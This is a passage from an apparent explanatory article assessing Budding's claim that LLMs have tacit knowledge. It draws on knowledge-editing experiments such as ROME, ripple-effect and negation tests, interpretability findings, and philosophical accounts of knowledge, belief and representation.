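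Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, tested this more systematically. In one example, they edited GPT-2 XL to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They also tested whether a model edited to give Rome as the capital of Canada would complete "Rome is the capital of" with "Canada". The editing method ROME succeeded on the original prompts at least 96% of the time in both GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B. On a test of synonyms, in which the new answer had to appear as an occupation ("linguist") instead of a field ("linguistics"), success fell to 52% and 58%. On the reversal test, it was about 25% and 33%.

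Meng and colleagues had already noted the problem with reversal. They say that the model stores the two directions separately, so changing both takes two edits. Budding could accept this and say that there are two facts, each with its own common factor, because Davies's condition is always relative to a pattern. That seems consistent, but it makes the knowledge much narrower than what we usually mean when we say that someone knows the capital of Canada. The synonym failures are harder to handle this way, because toothache and tooth pain are the same thing and Budding's patterns are supposed to be patterns of meaning.

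The factor seems too broad in another way. When the model reaches the end of "Eiffel Tower", it has not yet processed the question, so the value has to carry many properties of the tower. Editing it to change one property may disturb the others. CounterFact's neighbourhood score would not detect this, because it tests the same kind of fact about *other* subjects. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested other facts about the *same* subject, such as whether giving the musician Prince a new sibling changed the model's answer about his mother. After ROME edits, GPT-2 XL correctly answered only 37.6% of the questions it had got right before.

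These results suggest that the edited component is a common factor for a name, or for whatever the model associates with it, whereas Budding's toy network needs a common factor for each fact. Perhaps each fact corresponds to a separable part of the value vector and ROME is too imprecise to change one part alone. In that case, ROME's success is not evidence that the separate parts exist.

### Consequences of an edited fact

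If Lionel Messi moves to a team in another country, the league he plays in changes, and his country of residence probably does too. Cohen and colleagues call such changes ripple effects. They tested three editing methods, including ROME, for these effects and counted only edits that had worked on the original question. They also made sure the model already had the other facts it needed. Average accuracy across their tests was between 38% and 66%.

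Accuracy varied greatly with the kind of test. When the question used an alias, such as "Prince Roger Nelson" for Prince, accuracy was at least 86.8% in every setting. This is good evidence of sharing beyond a fixed string of words, although this alias repeats part of the name. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, accuracy was 26.5% for logical consequences (if A is B's sibling, B is A's) and about 38% for questions that combined the new fact with another.

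The models did better when the researchers left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt, after the word "Imagine". On LLaMA, this method scored 29 percentage points higher than ROME on average. Since the model could often draw the consequences of a fact in the prompt, its poor results after editing don't simply reflect an inability to draw them.

Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge don't require ripple effects. A model could have one common factor for Messi's team and another for his country of residence, each learned from different texts. Changing the first would then leave the second untouched, and the model would still count as having tacit knowledge of both. Poor scores on ripple-effect tests are therefore compatible with Budding's claim, but they limit what it explains. An engineer who corrects one fact can't assume that the model's related answers will change to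 match.

These experiments also show how different a factor for one whole fact is from the reusable states Evans had in mind, one for each word. Each ROME edit is specific to one name and one new answer. Niu and colleagues found that edits to grammar were just as specific. When they edited GPT-2 XL to follow "the authors" with "is", the model still used "are" after other plural subjects, such as "the pilots". We should expect this from a change to one entry in a memory, and it leaves open whether the model has a general rule of agreement that the edit bypassed.

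### Editing newer models

Work on newer models has mostly made the editing evidence look weaker. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied nine recent methods to Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. In their main example, they changed the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited model completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", as intended, but it did the same after "is not". Even inserting the statement that her language is *not* English led to the answer "English". All nine methods failed on negated questions in all four datasets, and did much worse when the model had to judge the edited fact true or false.

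Liu and colleagues conclude that editing probably exploits shortcuts, linking "Darrieux" to "English" regardless of the words in between. This weakens Budding's case, because such a link is systematic relative to the wrong pattern. It covers every prompt that mentions the name, including those for which "English" is the wrong answer. How much it weakens the case depends on how well the unedited models handle negation. If they also tend to produce "French" after "is not", the original knowledge may be equally crude.

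Other studies criticise the scoring. Meng and colleagues counted an edit as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one, even if the model would produce a different answer. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports an extreme case in which the success rate after 1,000 edits with a method called MEND was 51.5% by this standard, but 1.8% when the model had to produce the new answer and avoid the old one. This criticism matters less for the ROME results in the table, because the new answer led by almost 98 points on the original prompts.

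*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) objects that many evaluations use the same prompts for editing and testing, and finds that methods fail badly when researchers make many edits in succession. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) finds that most methods that change weights struggle even with a single edit when the new information is a whole event rather than a single fact. I would give the failures with successive edits little weight. They show that editing is an unreliable way to maintain a model, but the model could have had common factors before a hundred overlapping changes to its weights ruined them.

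### Mechanisms the model already has

Budding also worries that a single unit in a network often takes part in several unrelated processes. If so, changing the unit would affect all of them, and common factors might have no clear boundaries. But a common factor could be a pattern of activity across several units. Researchers often look for such patterns with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to break a model's activations down into many patterns, only a few of them active at a time. These patterns are usually easier to interpret than single neurons.

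This supports the possibility that specific common factors exist, but doesn't establish it. A pattern with one clear meaning may be active for only some of the relevant prompts, and a fact may still depend on hundreds of such patterns.

Some single neurons also seem fairly specialised. In BERT, an older language model, Niu and colleagues found one neuron that was important for both "these" and "those". Switching it off made plural words less likely in general, including "several" and "both", which they hadn't used to find the neuron. This looks quite like a causal common factor for plurals. But switching off the neurons they found changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect word, so the model usually made the same choice without them. The plural neuron also affected "scattered", which often occurs with plural nouns but doesn't require one. Niu and colleagues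 conclude that such neurons store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge. In Davies's terms, the neuron may be a common factor for a pattern of word use that only roughly matches the grammatical rule.

The best evidence for reusable factors comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study that did not edit the model's weights. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features (interpretable patterns of activation) for Texas and for naming a capital, which together led to "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found features for "opposite" and "small" that the model used in English, French and Chinese, though the prompts in these languages share hardly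 any words.

This is closer to what Davies asks for than anything in the ROME results. The Dallas example also resembles Evans's speaker, since one component supplies the state and another the relation. It supports the claim that at least one fairly modern model has causal common factors. But the Dallas prompt also activated a more direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to combine reusable parts with something more like memorisation. The researchers say their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

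## Is this knowledge, and how have readers responded to the paper?

Even if a model contains a causal common factor for the Eiffel Tower's location, many philosophers would hesitate to call this knowledge. They often take knowledge to be justified true belief, or something close to it, and think that believing something requires having the concepts involved. On this view, someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France must have some idea of what France is and what a capital is.

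Tacit states seem to fall short of this, for reasons Budding describes, citing Evans, later work by Davies, and Neil Gascoigne and Tim Thornton's book *Tacit Knowledge*. A speaker may tacitly know a grammatical rule without having the concepts needed to state it, and is often unaware of knowing it. The speaker also uses the rule for little besides forming sentences, whereas a belief can serve many purposes. Someone who believes that a mushroom is poisonous can leave it out of the soup, warn a friend about it or serve it to an enemy.

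This dispute is much older than LLMs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether human speakers' linguistic knowledge might be a kind of know-how, or knowledge isolated from the rest of what they know. Budding leaves the dispute open. She keeps the word "knowledge" because Davies and many AI researchers use it, and she defends only the claim that tacit knowledge can help explain what LLMs do.

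This answers less of the title question, "What do large language models know?", than a reader might expect. Replacing "tacit knowledge" with "causally systematic structure" throughout the paper would leave all its predictions about interventions unchanged, so someone who thinks that LLMs know nothing could accept every one of them.

### Do the objections apply to facts in LLMs?

The objections were mainly about grammar, and they apply differently to facts like the Eiffel Tower's location. A speaker usually can't state the rules of grammar, but an LLM can produce the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", so comparing it to an inarticulate speaker is less apt here. The fact is tacit only in that the model has no stored statement of it to look up. Still, producing the sentence doesn't show that the model has the concept of a city.

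Experiments can partly answer whether the model can use the fact for only one task. After the ROME edit, GPT-J used the tower's new location to give travel directions, not just to complete a single sentence. But Cohen and colleagues found that edited models often fail to infer what follows from a new fact. The evidence so far suggests that the model's state is somewhere between an isolated state and an ordinary belief.

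A more serious problem with the word "knowledge" is that only truths can be known, and Davies's conditions do not mention truth. Nobody can know that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, because it isn't, but an edited model could meet the conditions with a component that yields "Rome" for every prompt about the tower. Budding gives a more realistic example in another context, where a model learning what doctors are typically like might pick up the stereotype that they are male. If one component produced this assumption across many prompts, the model would have "tacit knowledge" of something false. "Tacit belief" or "tacit information" would be a better name for what meets the conditions.

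### When researchers can decode a rule

The word "tacit" is also ambiguous. Budding calls a rule epistemically tacit if it takes a lot of work to find, and metaphysically tacit if nobody could describe its structure in terms of meaning, even in principle.

A rule that researchers can decode is therefore explicit in the metaphysical sense, however hard it was to decode. For example, researchers needed special tools to find the Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but could then say what the features stood for. If their description is right, whatever the model knows through these features is epistemically tacit and metaphysically explicit.

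In a footnote, Budding adds that the metaphysical sense still depends partly on the observer. A structure that can't be described in everyday words may still be describable in technical vocabulary. It would be very hard to show that a rule is tacit in this sense, because a failure to describe it may only mean that nobody has the right concepts yet.

### Other ways to decide what a model knows

In *Do Artificial Neural Networks Know?*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, Thalmann (2026) applies different standards to a neural-network learner called CLERE and reaches a less favourable conclusion. Thalmann finds that justified true belief doesn't straightforwardly apply to CLERE, because belief and justification traditionally require a subject with a point of view that can respond to reasons. One could still speak of something like knowledge if the system had well-calibrated degrees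 of confidence, supported by checks on the evidence. One could also treat it as a process whose outputs deserve trust when people have good independent indications of its reliability.

In the thesis, Thalmann grants CLERE only a thin kind of know-how, the ability to perform well in the domain it was trained on. For richer accounts of tacit knowledge, Thalmann draws on Michael Polanyi, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell", and the sociologist Harry Collins. Polanyi's tacit knowing involves a body and an intention to mean something. Collins's collective tacit knowledge requires taking part in a community whose members hold one another to its standards. CLERE has none of this, and the fact that people can't see how it works does not make its knowledge tacit.

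Budding could agree with much of this. A network that memorised every answer separately would be just as opaque as a systematic one, but it would have no tacit knowledge by Davies's conditions. The thin know-how rests on performance, so it is closer to what Budding calls conformity to a rule. The two verdicts differ mostly because Thalmann asks what kind of subject can have tacit knowledge, while Davies's conditions concern how a system produces its answers.

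Another approach is to ask about belief instead of knowledge. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein responded to claims that a probe could read an LLM's beliefs off its activations. They objected that a state that carries information is a belief only if the system also uses it, meaning that the state drives behaviour in a way that fits its content. They later proposed four requirements for belief, which a representation can satisfy to different degrees. They said that the better it satisfies them, the more helpful it is to think of it as a belief.

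If we treated tacit knowledge in the same way, Budding would not need a cut-off for how many paraphrases a common factor must cover. We could say that a model has more of what Davies described if its common factor covers more paraphrases. But then "Do LLMs have tacit knowledge?" would no longer have a yes-or-no answer.

A third comparison is with representation. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) say that an internal state usually represents something only if it reliably carries information about that thing and the system uses the information. They also require that the state can be wrong, and they illustrate a test for this with a model that gives a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe reads "plural" from the internal state, and shifting the state to "singular" corrects the verb, then the model probably made the mistake because it misrepresented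 the subject.

Davies's account differs from this in two ways. A state that represented the tower's location but affected the answer to only one prompt would not be a common factor. And a common factor need not represent anything, because Davies requires only the inputs and outputs to have meanings.

That second difference matters for the older models in Budding's evidence. Millière and Buckner note that training a model to predict the next word doesn't seem likely to give its states the function of tracking things in the world. They report an argument that later training on human preferences can supply such a function. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had no such training, so on this argument it is doubtful whether the component that ROME edits is about the actual tower at all. This doesn't undermine Budding's account, which doesn't need the component to be about anything, but it would be a problem for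 anyone claiming that GPT-J knows where the tower is in the ordinary sense.

### The dissertation and the Paris test

Budding developed the account further in a dissertation, *What do language models know when they know language?*, for which Eindhoven awarded a doctorate on 26 November 2025. In it, Budding asks how to explain the behaviour of LLMs in general, and tacit knowledge is one part of the answer. Budding defends a cognitivist approach, which explains behaviour by positing cognitive states and processes such as mental representations. This seems a stronger commitment than the paper's, which leaves open whether causal common factors represent anything.

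Budding uses the philosopher Rosa Cao's "representational pragmatism" to constrain such explanations. Budding argues that it gives clear conditions for when a pattern of activity is a representation that actually explains something. Without such conditions, a researcher could call any pattern that correlates with Paris a representation of Paris.

In the dissertation, Budding also addresses whether interventions on neural networks should be interpreted causally at all, a question raised only at the end of the paper. The discussion builds on James Woodward's account of causal explanation. Roughly, one thing causes another if changing the first, without affecting the second by any other route, would change the second. An intervention that affects the second only through the first is often called surgical. If an edit to the Eiffel Tower component also damaged the layer's handling of cities in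 general, we could learn little about that component from a change in the answer.

Woodward's standard is better than just checking whether an edit worked, but it probably isn't enough for Budding's purposes. Even if all the edits that Hase and colleagues made to different layers of GPT-J were surgical, they would not show which layers had been producing the original answer.

The dissertation then evaluates two explanation methods based on interventions, whereas the paper relied on one study. Budding concludes that there is convincing but preliminary evidence that at least one of the two methods identifies tacit knowledge in current LLMs. This main empirical claim is about as cautious as the paper's. The last chapter discusses possible uses of the framework, such as reducing bias.

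Budding described a more demanding test in *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, an interview in the university magazine Cursor. After someone changes a model so that it places Paris in Italy, the test is whether the model also places the Louvre and the Eiffel Tower in Italy. If it does, she says, one might argue that it has some form of knowledge.

The paper's conditions are less demanding than this, because the location of the Louvre is a different fact from the location of Paris. The interview's test is much closer to the ripple-effect tests, on which edited models did poorly, and to what people ordinarily mean by knowing where Paris is. The example suggests that the paper's conditions capture only part of what interests Budding, though a short magazine interview is unlikely to give exact conditions. In the same interview, she calls tacit knowledge a limited form of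 knowledge and presents her work as a starting point.

### Citation and use

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a critique of the paper. Researchers have so far only cited and used it, and not often. General arguments against the view that LLMs have knowledge, such as those in the Vienna thesis, bear on Budding's claim but are not replies to it.

Williams and colleagues cite the paper in a footnote without discussing its argument, listing it as one of nine further examples of technically informed philosophy that engages with research on the inner workings of neural networks. They also cite an earlier paper by Budding and Carlos Zednik for the idea that studying behaviour can suggest hypotheses about mechanisms. Millière and Buckner do not cite Budding, although their survey covers representation and belief in LLMs.

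Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) make the fullest use of Budding's notion in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, relating it to VaCoAl, a computer memory they designed. They call information "structurally tacit" if it affects some of a system's answers but no available question gets the system to state it. In their example, the futures that the Go program AlphaGo considers are structurally tacit if we can ask only for its next move, but become explicit if we can also ask to see its search tree, even though the program plays exactly as before.

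Other information exists only while a system runs in a certain way. When VaCoAl allows collisions between stored records, it comes to prefer direct routes through its data to roundabout ones. Repairing the collisions makes every step exact and open to inspection but removes the preference. Chuma and colleagues call such information "regime-bound". It fits neither of Budding's two senses very well. Outsiders can describe the preference with a formula, so it isn't beyond description, but no amount of work will get the system to state it.

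Chuma and colleagues present structurally tacit information as a counterpart to Budding's tacit knowledge, on the grounds that both play a causal role without being stated. The match is rather loose, because the same is true of the separate routes in a memorising network, which Budding introduced as an example of a system *without* tacit knowledge. The two notions also differ in the Eiffel Tower example. An LLM will state the tower's location if asked, so the fact is explicit by the VaCoAl definition but may still be tacit by Davies's.

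They also set Budding's view against that of Collins and Thorne, who argue that LLMs can't currently acquire the tacit knowledge scientists use to decide which papers to take seriously. Scientists form this knowledge by talking in small expert groups. Both views could easily be true, since a model might have a common factor for the Eiffel Tower and still lack a physicist's sense of which results to trust.

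### From tacit knowledge to understanding

Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge are too weak to show that LLMs understand language, and Budding deliberately leaves stronger notions of knowledge aside. Her toy network can meet the conditions, yet all it can do is answer "Paris" or "Berlin", and hardly anyone would say that it understands what a city is. So even if people's unstated grasp of their language counts as understanding, an LLM could meet the conditions without understanding language.

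Anyone who based this argument on LLMs writing grammatical sentences would also misread the condition of syntactic structure, which is not about grammar, as Budding warns in a footnote. More generally, good output is the wrong kind of evidence for her purposes. In the abstract of a December 2024 talk (Umeå University, *#frAIday*, 2024), she argues that we should not attribute knowledge of language on the basis of behaviour alone.

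Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge were not meant as a theory of understanding, so a case that LLMs understand needs a separate one. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) try to provide one in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They distinguish a hierarchy of three varieties of understanding and use it to organise findings about the internal workings of LLMs. They think these findings make it increasingly hard to maintain that LLMs merely imitate linguistic patterns, but only when combined with a theory of understanding.
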